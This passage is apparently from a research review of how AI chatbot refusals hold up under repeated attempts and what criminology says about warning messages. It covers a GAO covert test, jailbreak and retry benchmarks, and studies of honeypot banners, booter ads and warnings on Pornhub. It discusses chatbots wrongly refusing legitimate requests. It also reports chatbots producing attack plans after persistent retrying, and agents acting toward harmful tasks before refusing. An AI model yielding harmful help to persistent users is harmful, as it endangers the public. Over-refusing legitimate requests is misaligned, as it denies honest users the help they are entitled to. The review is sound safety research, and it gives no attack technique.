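Commercial chatbots have also helped people who kept trying after a refusal. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It asked two for help with an attack meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for help with one meant to cause economic harm. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as denials, removal of information or account suspensions, but GAO still obtained feasible attack information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. The chatbots combined existing information into plans within hours, which would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

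*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details from the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Their prewritten prompts failed on all four chatbots, and they succeeded only because they kept trying. They planned to stop testing a chatbot after 24 working hours without a useful result, but all four produced one in less than half that time. One company suspended the undercover account, but only after testing had ended.

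This is strong evidence that a refusal does not stop a patient, well-motivated person, but weak evidence about anyone else, because the investigators were doing their job and had no reason to fear punishment. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) points out that GAO's summary does not establish how often ordinary users could get the same results. The companies have also changed their products since the spring.

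OpenAI's response to GAO shows how a refusal rate can be misleading. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of less than 1%. GAO still considered the information it had obtained viable for planning an attack. Either those three replies were enough, or replies that looked acceptable individually were harmful together. A provider that grades each reply separately could miss the problem in either case.

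### How well current refusals hold

In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering 56 models. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). One of the index's five tests measures whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The company tests downloadable models without added filters, since a motivated user could run them that way. The first version covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out areas such as data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. Its results are therefore of little use for predicting how models would handle a request like the man's.

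Some models resist misuse for the gravest harms much better than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single attack on a model's safeguards succeeds. In reports from November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 44% chance against Neon. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so an unskilled user would presumably succeed less often.

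FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured robustness by the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity.

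Most people who retry are not skilled attackers, and the simplest thing they can do is ask the same question again. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how often that works. The evaluation platform Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 downloadable models running as agents in a sealed-off test environment. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests.

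These two averages imply that after a first refusal, at least one of the next four tries succeeded only about 16% of the time, or roughly 4% per try. A first refusal from these models was therefore a fairly good sign that repeating the request would fail. By contrast, the least reliable model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and with 68.3% of requests at least once. The second figure would also have been 44.2% if the model had always responded to the same request in the same way, and about 95% if its response had been random each time, so its behaviour was roughly halfway between the two.

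Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases the model refused only after taking some action towards the task. So even a firm refusal from an AI agent can come too late. Filters that check a request before the model responds should avoid this problem. Scale Labs, which runs its own leaderboard, also notes that blocks from these filters often persist when someone retries the request.

### What users learn when a refusal gives way

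Whether users learn to repeat a refused request can depend on how consistently a system refuses, as well as how often. Suppose two systems each refuse 90% of forbidden requests, but one always refuses the same requests and the other refuses at random each time. A user who tries one forbidden request up to five times has a 10% chance of getting an answer from the first system and a 41% chance from the second. Many users of the second system will therefore learn that repeating a refused request works, while users of the first will learn that it is pointless.

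Once a retry has worked, it matters little whether the earlier refusal was stern, kind or full of moral argument, because the user now knows that it was not final. In the earlier model of the decision to try again, one success increased the man's persistence from five tries to nineteen. Psychologists have found that animals and people tend to keep up a behaviour for longer after the rewards stop if it was rewarded only sometimes rather than every time. A chatbot that mostly refuses and occasionally complies rewards retrying in the same intermittent way.

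Wording can still influence people who stop at the first refusal. For everyone else, the argument is plausible but has little direct support. Google's attacker fits it well but is only one case. A proper test would compare how often people return with forbidden requests after refusals that held and after refusals that gave way, but no such comparison seems to exist.

### The cost of never giving way

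A system that gives the same answer whenever a request is repeated also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests. If its errors are fixed, one legitimate request in 20 goes unanswered however often people ask. If its errors are random on each try, only about one in 8,000 is still unanswered after three tries. Randomness therefore helps legitimate users who ask again, as well as people attempting misuse.

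Whether holding firm is worth refusing honest people depends on who receives the refusals and how much harm is at stake. Suppose twenty honest people receive a refusal for every misuser, and retrying works equally often for all of them. Holding firm is then worthwhile only if one successful misuse does more than twenty times as much harm as one mistaken refusal. Help with a chemical weapon easily exceeds that threshold. Questions about phone spyware are much closer to it, since the support worker's client may also be in danger.

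Developers who want to strike this balance need to know how often honest users can't get an answer to a harmless request, and some measurements undercount this. Scale Labs counts wrongful refusals on 500 harmless prompts but leaves out those that a provider's filter blocks. Retrying often doesn't get past these blocks, so the score omits some of the mistakes that users can do least about.

A system can avoid part of the conflict through partial compliance, by consistently refusing particular details instead of whole topics. It could explain in its first reply how to find spyware on a phone, but never explain how to install it secretly. The support worker would then have no need to retry, and the man would gain nothing by retrying. However, someone could still collect many acceptable details and assemble them into something harmful, as OpenAI's 325 replies may illustrate. The system therefore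 also needs some way to keep track of the whole conversation.

### Whether to give a reason

The support worker cannot tell from a bare refusal whether the system objected to the subject, her phrasing or what it took to be her purpose. If the system gives a reason, she can explain that the phone belongs to her client, who has asked for help. But the man can read the same reason and tell the same story. Brinsa sees this as the underlying weakness of chatbot safeguards, which rely on a signal that the attacker writes.

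Some reasons for refusing reveal more than others. "I don't help people get into someone else's phone" only states a rule, which the provider may well have published already. "I can't help because you mentioned your former partner" tells the man which detail to leave out. The support worker loses little if she gets only the first message, because she can see that her request doesn't break the rule and can say why. Providers would therefore do better to name the rule than the detail that triggered the refusal. The ethical reasons that Li, Wang and colleagues found in most refusals could reveal either, depending on how specific they are.

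Nobody seems to have measured how many honest requests succeed because a refusal gave a reason, or how many misuse attempts the reason helps. GAO withheld its techniques, so we can't tell from its tests whether its investigators learned anything from the reasons they were given.

The risk of explaining a refusal also depends on how consistently the system refuses. If a good enough story about the user's purpose can still get an answer, every specific explanation helps people write that story. The provider can explain refusals quite fully, with almost no added risk, when the system withholds the harmful detail whatever purpose the user claims.

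## Warnings shown to hackers and to buyers of online attacks

Besides giving a reason, a refusal can include a notice that use is monitored. Criminologists have tested similar notices on hackers, but showed them to people who had already broken into a system.

### Decoy computers with a warning banner

A honeypot is a decoy computer that researchers leave open to attack so they can watch what intruders do. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with honeypots. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes the set-up, which used the network of a large American university. To seem genuine, each computer rejected a preset number of password guesses before letting the intruder in. It then randomly displayed either a warning banner or nothing.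 Intruders could use the computer for 30 days before the researchers locked them out, cleaned it and put it back online.

The banner contained almost 90 words of legal text. It combined a ban on unauthorised use, a threat of disciplinary, civil and criminal penalties, and a notice that the institution recorded activity and might give evidence of crime to the police. The experiments therefore cannot show which part had an effect.

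The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or make intrusions less frequent. According to START's *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a news release from a research consortium that helped fund the work, the banner raised the probability of an earlier exit by more than 20%. If that means a warned intruder was 20% more likely to leave at any given moment, an average session of ten minutes would shrink to about eight minutes and 20 seconds. Maimon's example in the release, five minutes instead of ten, is a much larger reduction.

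The test for leaving at once counted only intruders who had gone within five seconds, and hardly anyone can read 90 words of legal prose that fast. The result on frequency is harder to dismiss. According to CrimeSolutions, the first experiment had 520 intrusions on the 42 computers with the banner (about 12 each) and 451 on the 44 without it (about 10 each), so there is no sign that the warning kept people from coming back.

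The banner appeared to shorten repeat intrusions less on computers with high bandwidth, but this finding is shaky because START and CrimeSolutions both report that bandwidth made no significant difference. If it holds, it would fit the earlier model of the decision to try again. A fast connection makes a hijacked computer more useful, for example for attacking other machines, so the same threat has a larger benefit to outweigh.

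CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective" based on this study and two later ones, while START credits them in its headline with deterring hackers. They disagree mainly about what should count as success. An intruder who leaves sooner has less time to copy files or attack other computers, which is restrictive deterrence even if he returns the next day. But a chatbot can give a harmful answer in seconds, so shorter sessions would help mainly against misuse that needs a long conversation, such as the hours of prompting in the US government's covert tests.

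### Shorter, politer and vaguer banners

In 2013, Theodore Wilson, Maimon and colleagues tested a two-sentence banner that began "This system is under continuous surveillance." Half of the computers also ran surveillance software. Intruders broke into 660 computers, and CrimeSolutions reports that the banner had no significant effect on whether they typed commands during the first intrusion or whether they returned. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in the same experiment, warned intruders were less likely to type commands during longer first sessions and during later intrusions. These narrower results are weaker evidence than the overall one, because dividing data into enough groups will produce some effects by chance.

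In a 2017 study of 553 intrusions, Alexander Testa, Maimon and colleagues examined what intruders did once they were inside a computer. They compared intruders who had administrator rights, which give full control of the computer, with those who had an ordinary account. The warning banner had no significant overall effect on whether intruders moved around the system or changed who could open its files. Accounts of the study conflict. A summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance lists this null result but then describes the banner's impact as significant. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), reviewing the study in *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime*, write that the banner reduced certain types of command. The summary clearly states that the banner did not reduce navigation by intruders with administrator rights. These intruders have more to gain, and they can often delete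 the records that the banner warns about.

Testa's study is also not fully separate evidence, because it probably analyses the same intrusions as the second experiment by Maimon and colleagues. Both used 502 computers over six months.

Howell and colleagues tested wording more directly, with 295 honeypots on a Chinese university's network. Intruders saw one of three banners or none, at random. The table covers the 478 break-ins in which the intruder typed at least one command.

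| Banner | Content | Break-ins with commands | Intruder began by looking around |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 132 | 61% |
| Polite request | "Greetings friend", congratulations on getting in, and a plea from an "over-worked admin" not to harm the system | 81 | 56% |
| Legal warning | Essentially the text that Maimon and colleagues used | 135 | 62% |
| Vague threat | "We have acquired your IP address", with a promise of no consequences for anyone who logs out now | 130 | 62% |

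Howell and colleagues tested whether threats make intruders more careful. A nervous intruder would presumably start by checking the surroundings, for instance by finding out who else is using the computer. The threats barely changed this behavior. Of 36 comparisons between a banner and no banner, one was statistically significant, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance.

The polite request also appears to have made intruders less likely to type commands, though Howell and colleagues do not dwell on this. If the 1,548 break-ins split evenly between the four conditions, intruders typed commands in about 21% of them after the polite request and in about 34% in each of the other three conditions, the two threats and no banner. Hattie Jones analysed the same data in 2014 and likewise found that the polite message deterred intruders, while both threats increased their use of commands.

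This is the best sign in the honeypot research that courtesy can work better than a threat. It also contradicts Howell and colleagues' reasonable guess that pleading with intruders shows them nobody is guarding the system. But the even split is an assumption, and the result comes from one network where some intruders may not have been able to read the banners. A polite request to someone already inside the system also differs from a polite refusal, because the intruder can comply with the request and still keep the access.

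### Were the intruders human?

Scripts carry out many break-ins, and they cannot read a warning or fear a penalty. Moneva and colleagues consider this the most important criticism of the honeypot experiments and attribute it to Vetterl's *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things* (2020). Vetterl also disputed the finding that banners shorten intrusions, which a replication published in 2015 had supported.

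Maimon had already rejected this idea in *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion* (2014), a University of Maryland press release. He described the intruders as "people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer", and said that his team could follow their keystrokes, but did not state what share of the intrusions this covered. In the experiment with the two-sentence banner, only 45% of intrusions included any commands, and on the Chinese network only 31% did. The rest may have been scripts testing whether a password worked, and some of the commands may have come from scripts too.

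Random assignment should spread scripts evenly between computers with and without a banner, so they would normally hide an effect on people rather than create one. If half of the sessions were scripts that ignored the banner, the effect on humans would be roughly twice the measured one. But unexpected text can also confuse a script and make it disconnect, which would look the same as a hacker being scared off. The null results may therefore understate a warning's effect on people, while the shorter sessions may overstate it.

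Even if every intruder had been human, the experiments would not closely match an AI refusal, because the computer gave intruders access and then showed them a warning. The nearest equivalent is a chatbot that displays a monitoring notice and then answers the question.

### Emails to romance fraudsters

One experiment avoided some of the uncertainty about bots by writing to suspected offenders. Romance fraudsters pretend to fall in love with people online and then ask them for money. Wang, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages Sent to Active Romance Fraudsters*, took 546 email addresses from a website where victims report such fraudsters and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group received an accusation and the news that a friend of the sender had recently been arrested for the same offence and faced five years in prison. The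 second group received only the word "Hey". The third received an offer to pay for a flight to visit the sender.

The emails reached 405 addresses. Of the recipients, 9% replied to the threat, 17% to "Hey" and 22% to the offer. "Hey" is the fairest comparison for the threat, because offering money encourages replies, and the difference between those two is borderline statistically significant. Threatened fraudsters also wrote less, averaging 1.8 words against 11 for the other two groups, with silence counted as zero. But one reply was 529 words long, and the difference in length just missed statistical significance.

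Only 13 people answered the threat. Seven denied everything, including one who promised to put the sender in prison for defamation. Wang and colleagues also count it as a success that fewer of the fraudsters who received the threat tried to continue the conversation without denying wrongdoing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fraudsters who were sent only "Hey" had no accusation to deny.

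The reply rate is a doubtful measure of deterrence. The accusation threatened the fraudster but also revealed that the sender would never pay, so even a fraudster with no fear of prison would have good reason to ignore the email and spend the time on someone else. Testing an accusation without the arrest story would have helped to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of knowing that the sender would not pay. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone defrauded fewer people afterwards, and they could not tell whether one person controlled several of the addresses.

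A warning does not make a former partner's messages less valuable to the man who wants to read them, whereas a fraudster loses the chance to profit once the target has seen through the scam.

### Arrests, takedowns and search ads

Unlike the emails, the market for online attacks provides a measure of how much offending took place afterwards. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young video gamers with little technical skill who want to knock an opponent offline, and some do not realise that this is illegal. Like a chatbot that helps with misuse, a booter lets people do harm they could not do alone.

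Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied how police action affected this market. They counted weekly attacks using decoy servers of the kind that booters exploit to relay traffic. They modelled the number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 as a rising trend with seasonal changes, since attacks increase in the school holidays. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the model, and looked for an event that might explain each one.

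| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| UK sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US sentencing over the attack network Mirai, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

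A weakness of this method is that Collier and colleagues found the falls in attacks before looking for events to explain them. Their timeline has about a dozen police and court events in less than three years, so a fall on a random date would have had a fair chance of coming soon after one of them. Some differences between countries support a causal link. After the Webstresser takedown, for example, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, where users had less reason to fear extradition. In the Netherlands, attacks rose by 146%, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

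Court cases had no consistent effect, and how harsh the sentence was does not seem to explain the differences. In April 2017 a British teenager was sentenced to 24 months for running a booter, and attacks did not fall significantly afterwards. The vDOS case ended in a suspended sentence, but attacks then dropped for three weeks. The effect of arresting customers is hard to judge from these data. In December 2016 police in several countries arrested 34 people and cautioned or interviewed about 100, but attacks were already low because the forum had closed its market in October.

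The lasting falls came when police or website owners made booters harder to find or use. In the earlier model, closing a booter lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds and raises the effort of trying, at least until the customer finds another one. After the FBI operation, some people looking for a booter would have landed on a seized website that displayed a police notice. This is probably the study's closest parallel to a refusal with a warning, since the customer asked for a service and got a notice instead. Collier and colleagues suggest that the notices may have put people off, but they cannot separate this effect from that of the booters no longer working.

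### The British ads

The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) also tried warning people before they bought anything. From late December 2017 to June 2018 it paid for Google ads that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The ads stated that DDoS attacks were illegal.

During 2017, attacks on UK addresses grew more slowly than attacks on US ones, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3. While the ads ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1, so growth in the UK stopped. It resumed after a spike in August, about two months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues conclude that the ads caused a "clear and lasting reduction", mostly by keeping newcomers out.

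Collier and colleagues do not think the ads worked mainly through fear of punishment. Regular users of booters tell each other that the attacks are harmless and more or less legal, and a short official message contradicts this before a newcomer believes it. In situational crime prevention terms, the ads removed an excuse. If they are right, such a message should have the most effect on people who are unsure of the rules, and little on those who already know they are breaking them. The man with the phone request could belong to either group.

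The evidence for the ads is weaker than the verdict suggests, because it compares one country's trend with others', and many things other than advertising can change a national trend. The vDOS sentencing took place in a British court at about the time the ads began, and attacks then fell by 20% for three weeks in the UK but hardly changed in the US. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that the NCA was also visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them. They report that in January 2018 people saw the ads about 12,700 times and clicked on them 517 times. Those numbers are small for a campaign that supposedly halted the growth in UK attacks, although a few heavy users can account for many attacks, and people can read an ad without clicking on it.

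### Which ads people click on

The Dutch police borrowed the idea in 2021, and Moneva and colleagues used the police campaign to compare four ad wordings. The ads appeared when people searched for terms such as "ddos tool" or "free booter". The table shows how often people clicked when an ad was at the top of the results.

| Approach | Headline | Clicks per 100 views |
|---|---|---|
| Social | "DDoS ruins it for everyone" | 9.3 |
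| Deterrent | "A DDoS attack is illegal" | 7.6 |
| Informative | "Do you want to DDoS a game?" | 7.0 |
| Reorienting | "Play fair; losers do DDoS" | 5.4 |

The social ad also asked whether readers wanted a prank to stop their friends from playing. Moneva and colleagues suggest that it worked best because gamers care what other gamers think of them. Google rotated the ads instead of assigning them at random, so the groups who saw them may have differed somewhat. But with tens of thousands of views, the gap between the social and the deterrent ad is unlikely to be due to chance.

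However, a click doesn't show that someone was deterred, and could even show the opposite. Someone who reads that DDoS attacks are illegal and closes the browser has responded as the police hoped but counts as a failure in these figures, while someone who clicks on "Do you want to DDoS a game?" may be looking for a tool. About 85% of those who clicked left the police's page immediately and the rest stayed for an average of 17 seconds, so they learned little more. Moneva and colleagues accept that their study measures engagement and that the effect on attacks needs separate research. An AI company would have the same problem if it judged refusal messages by how many users follow a link to a help page.

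### Did the later ads reduce attacks?

Moneva and Leukfeldt then did that research, evaluating seven national campaigns in six European countries with the same source of attack data that Collier and colleagues used. For each campaign, they compared the change in attacks with the change over the same period in similar countries that ran no ads.

| Country | Period | Change in attacks | Statistically significant? |
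|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | January to April 2021 | +6% | No |
| Netherlands | August to December 2021 | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark | December 2021 to March 2022 | −27% | No |
| Finland | December 2021 to March 2022 | +14% | No |
| Norway | December 2021 to early March 2022 | −7% | No |
| Portugal | December 2021 to March 2022 | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden | December 2021 to March 2022 | +3% | No |

The only two significant results were a fall in attacks in Portugal and a rise in the Netherlands. The more natural explanation is that attack numbers fluctuate for unrelated reasons, since it would be odd to credit the ads with the fall but not blame them for the rise. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it decided that the police had broken its advertising rules.

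The ads may still have had some effect, because the study could only have detected a large one. Even a 27% fall in Denmark was not distinguishable from chance. Many attacks also come from abroad, where nobody saw the ads. In data from one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If the ads had cut those domestic attacks by a fifth, the total would have fallen by only about 10%, and the study would probably have missed it.

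Moneva and Leukfeldt offer several explanations for the contrast with the British result. One is that the home visits, alone or combined with the ads, produced that result. Another is that the NCA's ads all stressed illegality, while the later campaigns mixed in social messages. The original finding may also not have been robust. The home visits seem the most plausible explanation, because they gave people a reason to believe the ads. A teenager who hears that the police have been to a friend's house learns more about how likely he is to be punished than he could from a search result. This would suggest that an AI provider's monitoring notice works better if users also know of people whose accounts the provider has closed, though nobody has tested that with booters or chatbots.

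Police have continued to combine these methods. On 11 December 2024 the National Crime Agency announced Power OFF, an operation across 15 countries in which police seized 27 booter websites and arrested three administrators in France and Germany. The agency launched new Google ads in the UK the same day. It also announced that officers would arrest or warn British users of the seized websites, depending on how serious their offences were. The effect of the ads is almost impossible to separate from the effects of the website closures and the public threat to users, because all three came at once. Showing the ads in only some parts of the country at first would have given researchers a comparison.

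## Warnings shown to people searching for child abuse images

Warnings about sexual images of children usually appear when someone types a search or clicks on a link, in place of what they wanted to see. This makes them much closer to AI refusals than the warnings in the honeypot experiments, which hackers saw only after they had got in. Researchers have studied these warnings in randomised trials and on one of the world's largest pornography sites.

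### A fake advertisement on a fitness website

Because researchers cannot offer people child abuse images, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, used a legal substitute, "barely legal" pornography, which presents young-looking adults as if they were minors. They set up a decoy fitness website with an advertisement for a fake pornography site, and promoted the fitness website on social media to Australian men aged 18 to 30. Over 16 months, 419 people clicked on the advertisement, unaware that they were in a study. The researchers randomly sent 100 of them straight to the pornography site's entrance page and showed the rest one of four full-screen warnings first. Those who saw a warning could leave or click through to the entrance page. Anyone who then tried to enter the site got a maintenance message.

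According to CrimeSolutions, all four warnings began by telling users that the women on the site were just above legal age but might look younger. The table paraphrases the rest of each warning.

| Warning | People | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 27% |
| This material may lead viewers to become aroused by children | 74 | 38–49% |
| The people shown may suffer long-term distress | 65 | 38–49% |
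| Police may use IP addresses to track users | 81 | 49% |
| Viewing may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest | 99 | 52% |

The less effective of the two harm messages turned back 38% of the people who saw it, and the other turned back between 38% and 49%.

The messages about tracking and illegality both did reliably better than no warning. Prichard and colleagues used a one-sided test, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant, but both differences are also significant in a two-sided test. In groups this small, the difference between 38% and 27% could be due to chance, so at least one of the harm messages may have had no effect.

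The trial shows less clearly which warning works best. The results for the tracking and illegality warnings differ by only about three people. Even the largest difference between two warnings, 38% against 52%, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is therefore good evidence that a warning about the law deters some people, but only weak evidence that it deters more people than a warning about harm.

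That hint is still of some interest because most AI refusals give an ethical reason, which resembles the message about distress. But barely legal pornography features consenting adults, and some viewers probably did not believe that the performers were suffering. The man who wants to read his former partner's messages knows her, so he may find the harm harder to dismiss.

Other experiments have compared warnings about computer security. A 2022 review by Prichard and colleagues describes one by Silic and Back in which people were about to install malicious software. Without a warning, 10% did not install it. The figure was 34% when the warning cited security policy, 44% when it called the software illegal and mentioned monitoring, and 63% when it said the software could harm the user. The policy warning was the least effective of the three, which suggests that refusals citing only the provider's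 guidelines may be weak deterrents. The warning about harm to the user was the most effective, but an AI system could honestly give that warning only where the danger is real, for example if a spyware app also exposed the data of the person who installed it.

Specific warnings may also work better than vague ones. In *Gaming Tasks as a Method for Studying the Impact of Warning Messages* (Haddad, Sauer and colleagues, 2020), 35 male students chose between simulated shopping sites, some of which carried malware. Warnings that spelled out the danger kept more students away. Using the word "warning", "hazard" or "stop" made no reliable difference, and neither did a picture of watching eyes, meant to make people feel observed.

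### Offers of help instead of threats

In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) also tested messages that contained no threat. One read "Concerned about your porn use?" and gave the address of a men's support service, and 60% of the people who saw it turned back. When a picture was added, 53% did. A third group saw the message about police tracking with a photograph of an arrest, and 65% turned back. All three messages did reliably better than no warning.

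The plain offer of help did at least as well as the plain message about police tracking, which turned back 49%, though the difference could be due to chance. Prichard and colleagues expected the police messages to work and were surprised that the offers of help did too.

The effect of the pictures is harder to interpret. The 2024 paper concludes that they did not make the warnings more effective, but the 2022 review, using the same figures, concluded that a picture seemed to strengthen the police message. The 16-point gap behind the earlier conclusion would be statistically significant on its own, but it is less convincing as one of many possible comparisons among seven messages.

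All seven messages were also compared with the same control group of 100 men. If those men happened to be unusually keen to continue, every warning would look more effective than it was.

An offer of help is attractive in AI refusals because it does little harm to innocent people. The support worker who asks about spyware might abandon her question if she read that police could track her, but a helpline number would merely be irrelevant. Li, Wang and colleagues worry that concern for the user can sound like an accusation. The message in the trial reduced that risk by asking a question and letting readers decide whether it applied to them. Although nobody seems to have tested it, a refusal to the man could do something similar by declining to help with the phone and adding that a counselling service is available if he is finding the separation hard.

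### The wording or the interruption?

A threat of arrest and an offer of counselling had surprisingly similar effects, possibly because the interruption matters more than the words. Every warning covered the whole screen, so people had to stop, read something and click again, while the control group had no such page. None of the trials included a neutral page that said only "Click to continue", so they cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of the pause.

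The team's other experiment, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), shows where people dropped out. The researchers advertised another fake site, which offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of the 528 people who clicked, some saw a text warning, endorsed by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Others saw the same text with a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and then being arrested.

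| | No warning | Text | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the advertisement | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the entrance page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Tried to enter | 61 | 76 | 94 |
| Tried to enter, as a share of those who clicked | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| Tried to enter, as a share of those who reached the entrance page | 64% | 78% | 80% |

Both warnings reduced attempts to enter, but the five-point difference between them is not statistically reliable. Prichard and colleagues suggest that the animation added little because the text already had people's attention.

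In the last row of the table, people who had clicked past a warning were more likely to try to enter than people who had not seen one. The warnings seem to have filtered out those with only a mild interest, and an extra page with no message might have filtered out some of the same people.

Every AI refusal already interrupts the user. If the interruption itself explains most of the warnings' effect, a bare "I can't help with that" would get most of the benefit. The two police messages and the illegality warning beat no warning by 22 to 38 points, and better refusal wording would then add much less than that.

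The trials also recorded only the first encounter with a warning, so a man who turned back could have found a similar site a minute later. Prichard and colleagues expect warnings to work better against real child abuse images, because people who heed a warning about legal material should be even more likely to heed one about a crime. But warnings could also work less well, because someone who deliberately looks for such images probably already knows the law. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, an interview study of people arrested for viewing these images, most participants had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one ignored it or clicked back and carried on. However, interviews with arrested offenders leave out anyone whom a warning stopped.

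### A warning and a chatbot on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub's owner, now called Aylo, introduced a warning on the site in the UK for searches that suggest an interest in child abuse images. If a search contains a term on Aylo's list, the user sees the warning instead of results. The list has more than 28,000 terms in several languages, according to *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, a web summary by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that combats such images.

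The original warning said that the material users had searched for was probably illegal and that children had been harmed in making it. It also offered confidential help from Stop It Now, a service of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, another child protection charity. In March 2022 the partners added reThink, a chatbot that appeared beside the warning. Users could press buttons to learn about the service or type a message, and it replied with answers its designers had written in advance.

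Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied the project up to August 2023. Several of the researchers had also run the Australian trials, in which people could click through the warning to the site. On Pornhub the warning came with a block, so the evaluation measures their combined effect. This makes the Pornhub intervention more like an AI refusal, but the evaluation less useful for judging the warning's wording.

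Counts of the warnings differ by source. The IWF recorded about 2.8 million chatbot displays between March 2022 and August 2023, while Aylo's web analytics recorded about 2.2 million. The evaluation's total of 4.4 million warnings for the whole project adds Aylo's lower figure to 2.2 million warnings from before the chatbot existed. With the IWF's figure, the total would be about 5 million, and the real number is higher still because the early records are incomplete. A third source, Aylo's session records, contains almost 2.8 million displays from only 12 of the months the chatbot ran. All these figures count displays, and one person can account for many of them.

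### Did forbidden searches decline?

The share of Pornhub's UK searches that triggered the warning fell over the two years from July 2021, and the trend is statistically significant. In July 2021, with only the static warning in place, about 101 in every 100,000 searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot running, the figure was 80. In July 2023, when the partners switched the chatbot off for most of the month, it was 88.

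Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced searches beyond the effect of the warning alone. The three July figures fit that conclusion, but they come from different years, and the partners had rewritten the warning twice in the two months before they switched the chatbot off. The conclusion fits less well with the data from after the chatbot came back in August 2023, when the share of forbidden searches was not reliably different from its level before the chatbot existed. These data cover less than a month, so they do not refute the conclusion, but they add to the doubt about whether the chatbot alone explains the July differences.

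It is even harder to tell whether the original warning worked. The data begin in July 2021, five months after the warning was introduced, so there is no baseline from before it. There was also no control group of users who searched for the same terms without seeing the warning. Anything else that changed over those two years could have contributed to the decline.

Users may also have learned to avoid the listed terms. Aylo keeps updating the list, but a search with a new code word is not counted until someone adds that word. An AI provider that counts flagged requests has the same problem.

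Searches for child abuse images appeared to fall by more after Google and Microsoft's Bing introduced a similar combination of warning banners and blocked results. Haddad and colleagues cite research that found an apparent decline of 67% in a year. That study also could not separate the effect of the banners from that of the blocks.

### How many people tried again?

Aylo's session records come closer to measuring persistence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, about 2.18 million sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of them triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call the sessions with only one warning the "desist group". Their counts also show how often sessions with several warnings triggered another.

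| Warnings so far | Sessions that got this far | Share that triggered another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |

The percentages rise because the people with the least interest drop out first, leaving a more determined group in each row than in the one above, not because the warnings encouraged anyone. An AI provider would probably see the same pattern after refusals, which is a reason to treat a fourth attempt quite differently from a first. On Pornhub, only about 2% of the warned sessions reached a fourth attempt.

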